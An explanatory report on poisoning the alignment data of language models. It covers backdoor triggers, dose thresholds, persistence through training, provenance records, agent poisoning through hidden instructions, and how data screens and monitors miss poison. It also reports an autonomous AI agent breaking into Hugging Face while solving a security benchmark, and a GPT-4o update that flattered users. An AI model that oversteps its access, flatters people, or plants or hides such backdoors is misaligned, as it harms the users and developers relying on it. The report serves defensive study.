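# Why a successful poisoning of alignment data would probably go unnoticed

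## What alignment-data poisoning is and where it could be noticed

Developers build a large language model in two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict what comes next in a document by training on an enormous quantity of text, most of it from the public web. A pretrained model can continue a recipe or a court judgment, but it does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests. It learns to do these things in the second stage, post-training, from a much smaller body of material called alignment data, which consists of demonstrations of good answers, judgments about which of two answers is better, and rewards. Alignment-data poisoning means deliberately adding to or altering this data so that the model learns something its developer did not intend. A poisoned model might pass its tests and then misbehave on a cue that only the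 attacker knows, or it might have a slight bias that nobody thought to measure.

### How alignment data shape a model, and who supplies them

Post-training usually starts with instruction data. Each example pairs a prompt with the answer the model should learn to give, and training adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make similar answers more probable. Training has no built-in test of whether an answer is good, so bad answers in the dataset also become more probable.

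Preference data affect the language model less directly. Each example holds one prompt, two answers and a label that marks the better answer. The developer typically uses these labels to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. In the standard recipe, if answers A and B score r_A and r_B, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a judge prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(r_B − r_A)). Equal scores give 0.5, and a two-point lead for A gives about 0.88. Training adjusts the scores so that these estimates fit the labels. The language model then produces answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A false label therefore affects the language model through the scores. Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model on the labelled pairs themselves, a method called direct preference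 optimisation. Where a task has a checkable result, such as whether a command works, a program can assign the reward.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, ran the whole sequence on a small scale. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters (weights) and turned each into an agent that operates a computer's command line. The instruction data mixed general examples with terminal commands and safe answers from a public preference dataset. The researchers then used direct preference optimisation on the same safety preferences, followed by reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program could check.

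Contractors write demonstrations and label preferences for alignment training, researchers publish datasets that anyone can download, and other models generate much of the data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, note that developers often gather fine-tuning data from external contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, though they add that researchers have studied the practicality of this less than the poisoning of web text. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, consider post-training data usually private, curated and safe. Neither group measured how easily an attacker could tamper with the data, which surely differs from one developer to the next. An attacker may not need to infiltrate a contractor, since Wu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, built poisoned datasets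 that also raise a developer's benchmark scores, which gives the developer a reason to adopt them.

### Poisoning, backdoors, triggers and untriggered biases

Poisoning is deliberate. A contractor who writes a few dozen cinnamon recipes to make the finished model recommend cinnamon is poisoning the data, while one who writes them just because they like cinnamon is only skewing it. The recipes may be identical in both cases, which is one reason why reading a dataset may not show whether it was poisoned.

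A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is in the input. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) works through a harmless case. A small model is trained to answer questions such as the capital of Peru correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong city. An attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of a fraction of the training questions and changes their answers to agree with whatever the user suggested. After training, the model still answers "Lima" to a user who suggests Quito, but if the same question begins with "Quartz ledger:", it answers "Quito". A tester who doesn't know the phrase would have to guess it to trigger the backdoor.

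The trigger is whatever activates the backdoor, such as a word, phrase, topic, writing style or circumstance. It can look ordinary. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) trained a model that answers in German when the name Michael appears in the prompt and in English when other names do. Hu and colleagues used file paths containing an AI company's name, which the victim's own machine would supply during normal work.

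Two rates describe how well a backdoor works. The attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears, and the false trigger rate is the share of ordinary prompts on which it appears. An attacker wants a high attack success rate and a false trigger rate near zero.

An untriggered bias is a planted leaning that is always present but is either small or confined to one subject. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) gave models a bias towards the United Kingdom, which shows up when someone asks for a favourite country. A tester can find such a bias without guessing a secret phrase, but has to ask about the right subject and then decide that the answer is odder than an unpoisoned model's would be.

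### How many poisoned examples it takes

According to Souly and colleagues, *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) showed early on that as few as 100 poisoned examples in the instruction data of T5, an older text-to-text model, were enough to make it treat an arbitrary word or phrase as negative. Research on pretraining tended to assume that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the data, say 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption the attacker has to poison more text as models grow, and the amount becomes unrealistic for the largest ones.

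Souly and colleagues tested the assumption by holding the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing model size and the amount of training text. They pretrained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 20 tokens of text per parameter (a token is a word or piece of a word). They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. For the two smaller models, they also tried half and double the normal amount of clean text. They repeated every configuration with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters from a real document, then a trigger string, then 400 to 900 random tokens, and was meant to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

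The measure of success was the rise in perplexity after the trigger. Perplexity is roughly how improbable each successive token of a text is, so fluent prose scores low and gibberish scores high. A rise of 50 already means visibly broken text. With 250 documents, the rise exceeded 200 at every model size by the end of training, while with 100 documents the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. This difference in proportion had little effect on the outcome.

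The study poisoned pretraining documents rather than alignment data, and producing gibberish in response to a trigger is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could plant. The largest model tested is small by current standards. The AI company Anthropic, which ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, says it remains unknown whether the pattern holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour.

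The same paper's fine-tuning experiments are closer to alignment-data poisoning. Souly and colleagues took Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that already refuses harmful requests, and trained it further on a mixture of ordinary harmless instructions, harmful questions followed by refusals, and harmful questions with a three-word trigger followed by compliance. They kept the last two equal in number and varied the harmless part from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Again, the attack success rate depended on the number of poisoned examples, and a hundredfold change in the clean data made very little difference. The model still refused when the trigger was absent or only approximately right. They got the same pattern from GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) independently supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples is what matters, with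 a threshold near 50 across fine-tuning sets of 1,000 to 10,000 examples and models of 1 to 8 billion parameters.

The absolute number of poisoned examples doesn't always determine whether an attack works. Draganov and colleagues found that their attack depended on the percentage, with 2,000 poisoned examples among 5,000 working as well as 4,000 among 10,000. One plausible reason is that their main attack has no trigger. Clean examples contain no information about what to do when a secret phrase appears, so they leave a backdoor largely intact, but every clean example may counteract a leaning that is always present.

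Clarke and colleagues report the stranger result that clean data strengthened the poison. Their 5,000 poisoned examples were lists of numbers, with no German in them, that a German-speaking version of the model had produced for a user named Michael. Training on these alone never made the student model answer in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary number lists for other users, the student answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to no others. When they fixed the training set at 30,000 examples, that rate peaked at 58.7% with 30% of the data poisoned and fell to zero with all of it poisoned.

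Their explanation is a simple regression argument. In the poisoned examples the number task and the name Michael always occur together, so nothing in the data separates the two as the cause of the trait, and the training penalty on large weights favours pinning it on the task. Clean examples of the same task without Michael break the tie. The effect was strongest when the clean data closely resembled the poison in task and format, and it still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. (Souly and colleagues built a similar contrast into their fine-tuning sets, where each triggered question with a harmful answer had an untriggered counterpart with a refusal. That may be part of why extra clean data did their backdoor so little harm.)

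Someone checking a model can't assume that a tiny percentage of poisoned data is harmless, because a few hundred examples or fewer can be enough. A trial run on the suspicious examples alone also offers little assurance, since Clarke and colleagues' poison appeared inert in that test.

### What makes a poisoning successful, and why success is quiet

Here, a poisoning counts as successful if the model learns the planted behaviour, keeps it through any later training, and otherwise behaves as it would have without the poisoning. Checking the last condition properly requires a clean control, which is a model trained the same way without the poisoned examples. Attack papers often call an attack successful once the model shows the planted behaviour at the end of the poisoned training run, but that standard is too weak for someone who must judge a finished model.

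Many poisoning attempts fail. *PoisonForge* (2026) tested attacks with only 10 poisoned examples on 12 models. The average success rate ranged from 21.1% for the weakest design to 57.7% for the strongest, which repeated the target name five times in each example. On two other tasks, the averages were 22.0% and 12.3%. Results also vary a lot between models. *ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) found that backdoors took hold in some models and had almost no effect in others. Sometimes a model learns only part of the intended behavior. In *The 'Sure' Trap*, GPT-3.5-turbo responded to the trigger almost every time once there were more than about 50 poisoned examples, but it said only "Sure" and stopped, so the attacker got no harmful content.

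Even when poisoning works at first, later training removes some of its effects. The pretraining backdoors that Souly and colleagues tested did not survive post-training. In a separate test, further training on clean text slowly reduced the attack success rate of a backdoor that switches a model's output from English to German.

Hu and colleagues got the opposite result a year later with a different design. They poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text with ordinary-looking documents, such as commit messages and manual pages, that stated the attacker's rule in plain prose. Under this rule, certain file paths call for a command that downloads and runs a script from the attacker's server. All the post-training data was clean. The attack hardly worked right after pretraining, because the model had not yet learned the chat format. The backdoor emerged when instruction training taught it that format.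 A prompt counted as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produced the malicious command. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the attack succeeded on 92.0% of prompts after instruction training, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. When the trigger was a rare string of characters instead of a file path, the final success rate was only 10.5%.

This experiment shows that a backdoor can survive clean instruction tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. It is not a case of alignment-data poisoning, because the poison entered before the alignment data did. Poison in the instruction data would have to survive only the preference and reinforcement stages.

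Hu and colleagues' poisoned models also looked normal. After pretraining, the 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, compared with 58.3% for the unpoisoned model. The false trigger rate on a standard set of ordinary command-line requests was 0.0%. Souly and colleagues compared a backdoored 6.9-billion-parameter model with its clean original on eight standard benchmarks and found no difference larger than one percentage point.

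There is a theoretical reason to expect small doses of poison to be hard to notice. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how much a model's predictions on clean text worsen as the poisoned fraction ε grows, and found that the damage roughly follows a power law, C·ε^a. They prove that if training responds smoothly to the poison, the exponent a is generically 2, so one tenth of the poison does one hundredth of the damage. Their training runs gave non-integer exponents that changed with model size and training time, so assuming an exponent of 2 would not give reliable predictions. But with any positive exponent, the damage approaches zero as the dose does. They used random corruption at higher rates than a careful attacker would, and did not measure whether any backdoor worked, so the theory covers only the side effects. Combined with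 the finding that a fixed number of examples can be enough to plant a backdoor, it suggests that in a very large training set the planted behaviour can persist while its side effects become too small to distinguish from noise.

All this creates a selection effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred attackers each try to poison a model. Sixty attempts fail, either because they never affect the model or because later training undoes them. Ten more make the model visibly worse at ordinary work, so the developers investigate, discard those models and train again. The remaining thirty poisoned models reach the public, all with normal scores on ordinary tests, because the developers discarded the models that did worse. Good benchmark results therefore barely help to distinguish these thirty from clean models. The attempts that developers catch are also a poor guide to the rest, because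 they are disproportionately the kind that disrupts the model's ordinary work.

### The public record, and the points where a poisoning could be noticed

Nobody has publicly confirmed an alignment-data poisoning of a major deployed model, as far as news coverage up to early December 2026 shows. The trade press still relies on laboratory results. *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* (Anand, 2026), published on 4 December, leads with the finding that fewer than 300 files can mislead a model. People do try to poison the web text that AI systems draw on. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit community devoted to this, with 46,000 followers by August, and reports that such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to falsely state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. A search summary may repeat a page it has retrieved, so the episode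 is not evidence that anyone altered a model's weights, let alone its alignment data. The lack of confirmed cases is also less reassuring than it looks, because successful poisonings are the least likely to be discovered and reported.

A developer can look for poisoning in five places, listed here roughly in the order they become available. Provenance records show who or what produced each training example, when, and what has happened to it since, so they can expose an untrustworthy source or an unexplained change before anyone reads the example. A person or a program can also search the data for odd phrases, wrong labels or suspicious clusters. After training, testers can examine the model's behaviour by hunting for triggers and by comparing its habits and the opinions it expresses with those of a clean control model. They can also examine the weights and the model's internal activity, where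 a backdoor may leave a mark even if no test prompt sets it off. After release, monitoring of real use may catch a behaviour that appears only when the attacker, or a user by accident, supplies the trigger.

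## Tracing where each training example came from

A developer can check where a training example came from only if someone recorded its source at the time, because the text itself rarely shows it. A good record would at least show whether a cinnamon recipe came from a saboteur or from someone who likes cinnamon.

### What a complete record would hold

Suppose a contractor writes a sample answer about getting a rental deposit back, and a reviewer later shortens it. The record should name the contractor, or give an identifier that the contractor's employer can match to a person. It should also show when the contractor wrote the answer and any AI model or other tool they used, with its version. If the answer draws on a web page, the developer needs the address and a saved copy, since pages change. The reviewer's edit needs its own entry, with the text before and after.

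The record for a preference label should show both where the two answers came from and who chose between them, because the person who chose usually wrote neither. If a program assigns the reward, the record should identify the version of the program.

A cryptographic hash makes silent changes to any of this detectable. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files produce the same string. If someone alters one comma in the deposit answer, its hash no longer matches the stored one. The hashes for a million examples take up only 32 megabytes. A developer can also hash the list of hashes to get a single value that changes if any example does. But the stored value has to be kept where an intruder can't change it, or the intruder could replace it along with the example.

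A hash doesn't show who supplied a file, so the supplier signs the hash with a private cryptographic key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the key's holder approved that exact file. Hashing and signing detect only changes made after someone applies them. If an intruder changes the deposit answer on a supplier's server the night before delivery, the developer will hash the altered version on arrival, and later checks will compare the file against that version.

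None of the leading developers publishes records of this kind for its alignment data, so outsiders can't tell whether they exist or how complete they are. The law requires much less. The EU's AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models publish a summary of their training content, and California's AB 2013, a 2024 law on training-data transparency, requires a high-level description of the datasets. A developer could comply with both without knowing who wrote any particular example.

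### Paid annotators and their vendors

Specialised vendors recruit many of the people who write and grade alignment data. Mercor, one of the largest, hires lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers to judge model answers. About 91% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build AI models, according to 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*, a Chinese summary of reporting by The Information. Mercor's customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, so a weakness in its records could affect several competing developers at once.

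The record of where an example came from can break when the vendor hands the data to the developer. The vendor knows whom it pays, but the developer may receive only files with worker numbers. If the vendor deletes the key that links those numbers to people, or lets workers share accounts, the developer can no longer trace an example past the vendor.

The trace can also fail earlier, when a worker pastes in a chatbot's answer and the record names a human author for text that a model wrote. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, gave crowd workers a summarising task and estimated that 33% to 46% of them used a language model to do it. The study was small, and vetted professionals may behave differently, but chatbots have also become far more tempting since then. Any bias in the model then enters the dataset under the name of a worker who may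 not know about it.

Intruders also target vendors. In March 2026, attackers got into Mercor through a poisoned version of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Meta suspended its work with the vendor and that OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations. Meta's pause was still in force in July. The attackers reportedly stole personal data, and possibly the methods that developers use to train their models, but were not reported to have altered any examples.

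An attacker who steals a developer's instructions to annotators learns what an ordinary example looks like, which makes it easier to write a poisoned one that blends in. An intruder who can read a vendor's files can sometimes change them too. A developer could rule out such changes only by comparing the files it received with hashes that the annotators' own software computed when each example was written, and no vendor or developer has said publicly that it keeps such hashes.

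### Public datasets and scraped demonstrations

Public datasets are often built from other public datasets. Someone collects conversations, someone else filters them, and a third person merges the result with two more collections and uploads it under a new name. Each step may drop the documentation of the one before. The Data Provenance Initiative, a group of volunteer researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets in 2023 and found that popular hosting sites omitted the licence for over 70% of them, with error rates above 50%. A dataset's licence is much easier to track than the authorship of each example, so where even the licence is missing, there is little hope of learning who wrote a particular example.

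The hosting site is another weak point. In July 2026, an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many of the public datasets and models that developers build on. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but no evidence of tampering with public datasets or models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) traces the intrusion to OpenAI models that were trying to solve a security benchmark, so poisoning was apparently not the aim. Developers who had stored hashes of their downloaded datasets before July could check the current copies against them without relying on Hugging Face's investigation.

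When a site names a contributor, it identifies only the account used. StepSecurity, a security company, analysed an attack on Microsoft's open-source code in which someone used a compromised publishing token to upload a package directly, bypassing the project's automated checks. On 5 June the same contributor's account pushed a malicious change into one of Microsoft's code repositories. Hours later GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories. The attack targeted software, but a dataset that accepts contributions from named accounts has the same weakness, because its log would attribute an attacker's changes to the contributor whose account was used.

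For demonstrations scraped from the web, such as forum answers or tutorials, the scraper can record an address and a date, but someone else may have taken over the page the week before. A hash can prove that the page changed after the scrape, though most such changes will be innocent. It can't show who was responsible for the scraped text.

### User ratings

Chatbots often ask users to rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and developers can turn these ratings into preference data or rewards. OpenAI disclosed in May 2025 that it had used such ratings as an additional reward signal in a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew because the model flattered people too much. The episode involved no attack, but it confirms that ratings from the public can reach the training of a major model.

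The developer should have better records here than for any other source, because its own servers produced the answer and logged the account, the time, the model version and the whole conversation. But the records don't identify the person behind the account. An account may need little more than an email address, and one person can open many.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel et al., 2025) showed that a hostile user could poison a model using only prompts and ratings. The user prompts the model to produce false or harmful content, then rates it favourably. After preference training on this feedback, the model became more likely to produce such content for other people, in conversations without the attacker's prompts. The researchers used this to insert invented facts, insecure coding habits, and fake financial news. They used their own training set-up, and commercial developers don't publish how they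 filter or weight ratings, so the number of ratings an attacker would need against a real product is unknown.

The attack also makes the "author" entry in a record misleading, because the developer's own model wrote the entire answer. A record that keeps only the answer and its rating would list a trusted model as the source and omit the prompt, the only evidence that points to manipulation.

### Text and recordings made by other models

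When models generate training data for agents, the data are recordings of what the agent saw and did at each step. A strong "teacher" model carries out thousands of tasks, the developer keeps the recordings of those that went well, and a cheaper "student" model learns to imitate them.

Other companies also handle the recordings. In October 2026, the AI hosting company Fireworks AI discovered that someone had misused its internal credentials. David (2026), in *Fireworks AI Breach*, relays a statement from a Fireworks customer, the coding tool Cursor, that a key it had issued to Fireworks opened a store of coding-agent recordings. Passwords and keys in those recordings then led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace. Cursor's account describes tampering with the extension, not the recordings, but it shows that an outside company's lost key can be enough to reach such recordings.

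*Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) studied three ways to plant a backdoor in an agent. An outside supplier can slip altered recordings into the data it delivers. A model publisher can release a base model that already has a backdoor, which the developer then fine-tunes on clean data. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or a tool's output that the developer's teacher model will read. If the teacher follows them, it produces a poisoned recording without the attacker ever touching the dataset.

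This last route is the hardest to detect from provenance records, because every entry in them would be true. The right model made the recording at the stated time and on the stated page, nobody edited it afterwards, and the hash matches. The most useful entry is the source page, because a developer who later learns that a page was hostile can find every recording that involved it.

### How much poison the agents needed, and which safeguards failed

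The planted behaviour in all of these experiments was to send a user's private information to an outside server. Boisvert and colleagues used two standard agent benchmarks. One simulates customer service for a shop and has 4,000 clean training examples, and the other involves tasks on websites and has about 45,000.

In the customer-service setting, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 gave an attack success rate of 1%, and 100 gave 97%. A developer who tested 80 examples and saw almost no effect would therefore have been 20 examples away from an attack that nearly always worked. In the web setting, it took 225 poisoned examples to get any effect, and 454 gave a success rate of 99%. Larger models were no safer. With 200 poisoned customer-service examples, the attack succeeded 47% of the time on a model with 3 billion parameters and over 99% of the time on models with 7, 14 and 32 billion.

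When the researchers replaced a natural-looking trigger phrase with a string of random identifiers of similar length, the attack success rate in the web setting dropped from 98.2% to 8.4% at the same 5% dose. Thresholds like 100 or 454 therefore apply to particular attacks and are not safety limits.

Further training the backdoored base models on thousands of clean examples left the attack success rate above 90% in customer service and at 100% on the web. These models had been poisoned at rates of 50% and 25%, so the result provides little evidence about how well a backdoor planted at a much lower rate would last.

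The hidden-instruction route produced 200 poisoned examples in customer service and 1,242 on the web. The web recordings went through two rounds of automated quality checks, which let the poison through. After training, the student model obeyed the hidden text 100% of the time in customer service, up from 17%, and about 92% of the time on the web, up from 41%. The test used the same instructions as the trigger, so the student partly learned to be more willing to follow any instructions it comes across. Some of the rise may also come from fine-tuning making the student a more competent agent. Before fine-tuning, the web model completed only 0.6% of its tasks, and a model that can barely use a browser will also struggle to leak data through one. Separating these effects would require a control model fine-tuned on clean data.

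Boisvert and colleagues then tried several safeguards:

- Four off-the-shelf safety filters read the directly poisoned training data. None detected more than 8% of the poisoned examples in either setting, and the one with the highest detection rate also flagged 52% of the clean customer-service data, apparently because it reacts to addresses and card numbers.
- On the data from hidden instructions, one filter, AprielGuard, did much better. It caught 69% of the poisoned web examples with no false alarms, but only 10% in customer service. Two of the four filters caught nothing at all.
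- A method that looks for unusual activity linked to changes in the weights caught every attack on the backdoored base models, and also flagged 97% to 100% of harmless tasks.
- OpenAI's GPT-5 models, judging the agent's actions as it worked, gave wildly uneven results. GPT-5 mini detected every attack on the web without a false alarm, then missed every attack in customer service while flagging 89% of the harmless tasks.

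The researchers argue that even AprielGuard's 69% wasn't enough. It would have left fewer than 400 poisoned web examples, which they compare with the 225 that first produced an effect. But their direct-poisoning experiment needed 454 to reach 99%, and they don't report results for amounts in between, so the filter might have weakened the attack considerably. Their argument is stronger for customer service. The most sensitive filter would have left 158 of 200 poisoned examples, well above the 100 that sufficed in the direct attack, and the developer would have lost half of the clean data.

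The study used only supervised fine-tuning, in which the student imitates recordings. Boisvert and colleagues didn't test whether later reinforcement learning would remove the backdoors. They expected it wouldn't, because reinforcement learning rewards success at the task and the poisoned agents still succeed.

### Microsoft's account of poisoned coding agents

A year later, researchers at Microsoft turned to agents that write and run code on a user's machine. *Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft security post of 12 November, describes how poisoned datasets and poisoned model checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can make such agents run an attacker's code. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the same month that shares three authors with the post, measures an attack of this kind.

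Their attacker is more powerful than a dishonest annotator because they control the entire fine-tuning process. They then publish the finished model for others to download. The researchers fine-tuned models of 4 and 9 billion parameters on a mix of poisoned recordings and about 2,400 clean recordings of coding tasks. With one poisoned recording for every four clean ones, the attack worked at least 86% of the time on tasks similar to the training data, but only 33% to 63% of the time in unfamiliar code repositories. With one for every two, or about 1,200 poisoned recordings, the rate in unfamiliar repositories rose to between 84% and 95%.

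The poisoning also made the models worse at ordinary coding, which might have alerted someone. A short run of reinforcement learning on clean tasks repaired most of the damage. The smaller model's score on one benchmark fell from 31.0% to 24.1% after poisoning, then rose to 35.6%, above its original score. Its attack success rate barely changed, going from 94.8% to 96.2%. This supports the prediction in *Malice in Agentland*, at least for 12 training steps on a small model.

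Syros and colleagues conclude that a few poisoned examples are not enough to backdoor a modern coding agent reliably. This is mildly reassuring about the risk from a single bad contributor, though the researchers didn't search for the smallest dose that works, and a different trigger or target behaviour might need less. It doesn't reassure someone who downloads a finished model, because that person has no records for individual examples. A signature on the checkpoint would confirm who published it, but in this scenario the publisher is the attacker. Syros and colleagues call for more attention to model provenance, along with behavioural tests and tighter limits on what agents may do.

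### One contributor among a thousand

If 1,000 contributors each supply 1,000 examples to a dataset of one million, a single hostile contributor controls 0.1% of it, which sounds negligible.

Whether one contributor can supply enough poisoned examples depends on whether their number or their proportion matters, which the experiments haven't fully settled. If the number matters, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors, the contributor has plenty. If the proportion matters, as Draganov and colleagues found for a bias with no trigger, one contributor falls far short. The table applies both assumptions to the agent experiments.

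| Experiment | Poisoned examples | Attack success rate | If the number matters: share of one contributor's work | If the proportion matters: contributors needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boisvert and colleagues, customer service | 100 | 97% | 10% | 25 |
| Boisvert and colleagues, web tasks | 454 | 99% | 45% | 10 |
| Syros and colleagues, unfamiliar code repositories | about 1,200 | 84–95% | 120% | about 250 |

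Boisvert and colleagues added different amounts of poison to a fixed amount of clean data, so their results fit either assumption. Souly and colleagues varied the clean data, but only up to 100,000 examples, a tenth of the size imagined here. For a backdoor with a trigger, it is cautious to assume that one contributor in a thousand could be enough, even if nine-tenths of that person's submissions were honest. Draganov and colleagues used 40% of the data to plant a bias without a trigger, which by the same arithmetic would take 400 conspirators.

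Records of where each example came from reduce the reading needed to find the poison only when a reviewer already has reason to suspect a particular contributor. Suppose the contributor has planted 100 poisoned examples and, to be generous, that a reviewer recognises one on sight. A reviewer drawing at random from the whole million would need to read about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the reviewer already suspects this contributor, reading about 30 of the contributor's own examples gives the same chance, since one in ten is poisoned. Without any suspicion, the reviewer would have to read 30 from each of 1,000 people, which is 30,000 again.

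### What good records can and cannot do

A warning about poisoned data may come from outside, such as when a vendor reports a breach between two dates or a web page turns out to be malicious. A developer with complete records can then find every affected example in minutes. Without those records, it would have to either discard the whole delivery or keep data that may be poisoned.

A trace can also start from the model's behaviour. If a tester happens to find a planted behaviour and can reproduce it, the developer can retrain on half of the contributors' data, see whether the behaviour returns, and keep halving the group responsible. Ten rounds are enough to isolate one contributor out of 1,000, because 2 to the power of 10 is 1,024. Ten training runs take little compute for a small model but a great deal for a large one. The method also works cleanly only if a single contributor supplied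 enough poison to cause the behaviour alone. If several contributors each supplied a part, the behaviour might vanish whenever the halving separates them.

Removing the culprit's examples discards only 0.1% of the data, but it doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them. The developer has to go back to a checkpoint from before those examples entered and train again. Continuing to train on clean data is not a safe substitute, given how well the backdoors in *Malice in Agentland* survived it. The same applies to any data the poisoned model has since generated for other models. That data can look as harmless as Clarke and colleagues' number lists, but a record of which model version produced each example would identify it immediately.

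A record can show that a certain account submitted a certain text at a certain time and that nobody has changed it since, but no record can establish that a trusted contributor was honest. The account's owner may have lied about using a chatbot, lost a password, taken a bribe, or planned the attack from the first day of work. A patient attacker could also spread 100 poisoned examples over 100 accounts, so that each account has only one among its 1,000 examples. A reviewer who reads 30 of an account's examples has a 3% chance of seeing the poisoned one.

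## Screening the examples before training

When a developer can't identify a suspect from provenance records, they have to look for the poison in the examples themselves. Screening the examples takes far fewer resources than training a model and testing it, and it stops clumsy attacks, but it works badly when every example looks fine by itself.

### Reading a random sample

The simplest screen is to have people read some of the data. If k of N examples are poisoned, a random draw misses the poison with probability 1 − k/N, and n draws all miss it with probability (1 − k/N)^n. The chance of seeing at least one poisoned example is therefore

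1 − (1 − k/N)^n

In Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, 250 poisoned examples were enough at every model size. If a dataset of a million examples contained that many, reading 2,000 at random would give a 39% chance of seeing at least one, and reading 10,000 would give a 92% chance. At a minute each, 10,000 examples would take one person about a month, which a large developer can easily afford. Small datasets are even easier to screen. In the customer-service experiment, which used 100 poisoned recordings and 4,000 clean ones, checking about 120 recordings would give a 95% chance.

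But seeing a poisoned example only helps if the reader recognises it as bad. If readers recognise a fraction q of the poisoned examples they see, k/N in the formula becomes qk/N. The table shows the chance of finding at least one poisoned example when there are 250 in a million.

| Poisoned examples the reader would recognise | 2,000 readings | 10,000 readings | 50,000 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
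| All | 39% | 92% | over 99% |
| Half | 22% | 71% | over 99% |
| One in ten | 5% | 22% | 71% |
| One in a hundred | 0.5% | 2% | 12% |

Nobody knows q for an attack they haven't seen. It is presumably close to 1 for gibberish after a strange phrase and close to 0 for a cinnamon recipe. Readers also flag some ordinary examples by mistake. If they do this for one in a hundred, 10,000 readings produce about 100 false alarms and at most two or three real finds, and someone then has to tell them apart.

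### Screens that cover every example

A program can check every example in the dataset, so it doesn't depend on a sample happening to include poisoned ones. Draganov and colleagues tested the main kinds of automated screen in the revised version of *Phantom Transfer*, and their implementations are a good guide to how such screens work.

A word-frequency test compares the suspect dataset with a reference dataset. For each word, the test divides the word's share of the suspect text by its share of the reference text. If "quartz" is one word in 10,000 in the suspect text and one in a million in the reference text, the ratio is 100. The test then removes every example containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. Draganov and colleagues set the threshold so that the test would flag no more than 5% of a separate clean dataset.

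An AI judge is a language model that screens the dataset in two passes. It first reads up to 1,000 random examples and describes anything that looks like poisoning. It then goes through the dataset one example at a time and flags whatever fits the description. Like any spot check, the first pass can miss rare examples. If 250 examples in a million are poisoned, a sample of 1,000 has only a 22% chance of including even one. If the sample includes none, the judge's description of the poisoning can only be a guess.

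Outlier detection starts by turning each example into an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Each embedding can be treated as a point in space, where poisoned examples might form their own clump or lie far from the rest. Activation clustering groups the points and looks for a suspicious group. Spectral signatures finds the direction in which the points vary most and discards those furthest along it. SPECTRE refines this by first estimating what ordinary variation looks like. An isolation forest cuts the space at random and flags the points that end up alone after only a few cuts.

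A developer can have a second model rephrase every answer while keeping its meaning, in the hope of destroying any pattern hidden in the wording without having to find it. But the second model then writes the whole dataset and can introduce a bias of its own. In an experiment in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a model with a planted fondness for tigers was told to paraphrase an ordinary instruction dataset without changing its meaning, and a model trained on the result picked up the fondness. Rewriting is therefore safe only with a model that the developer already trusts.

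### What these screens catch

Draganov and colleagues first ran the word-frequency test and the judge on older attacks, one of which used the made-up word "BadMagick" as its trigger. Both screens caught every poisoned example without advance knowledge of the attack. The word-frequency test raised no false alarms. The judge flagged 6% of the other examples, but these had harmful content of their own.

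A developer with plenty of data can tolerate a false alarm rate of 6% by discarding every flagged example. In a million examples with 250 poisoned ones, the judge would flag about 60,000 clean ones, so only one flag in 240 would be correct, and investigating them all by hand would be impractical.

The other older attacks were subtler. One dataset gives a model the persona of Hitler, and another is built around Israeli dishes. A judge told how the attacks worked caught every poisoned example in both, with almost no false alarms. The word-frequency test caught all the poisoned examples in the Hitler dataset but none in the one about Israeli dishes.

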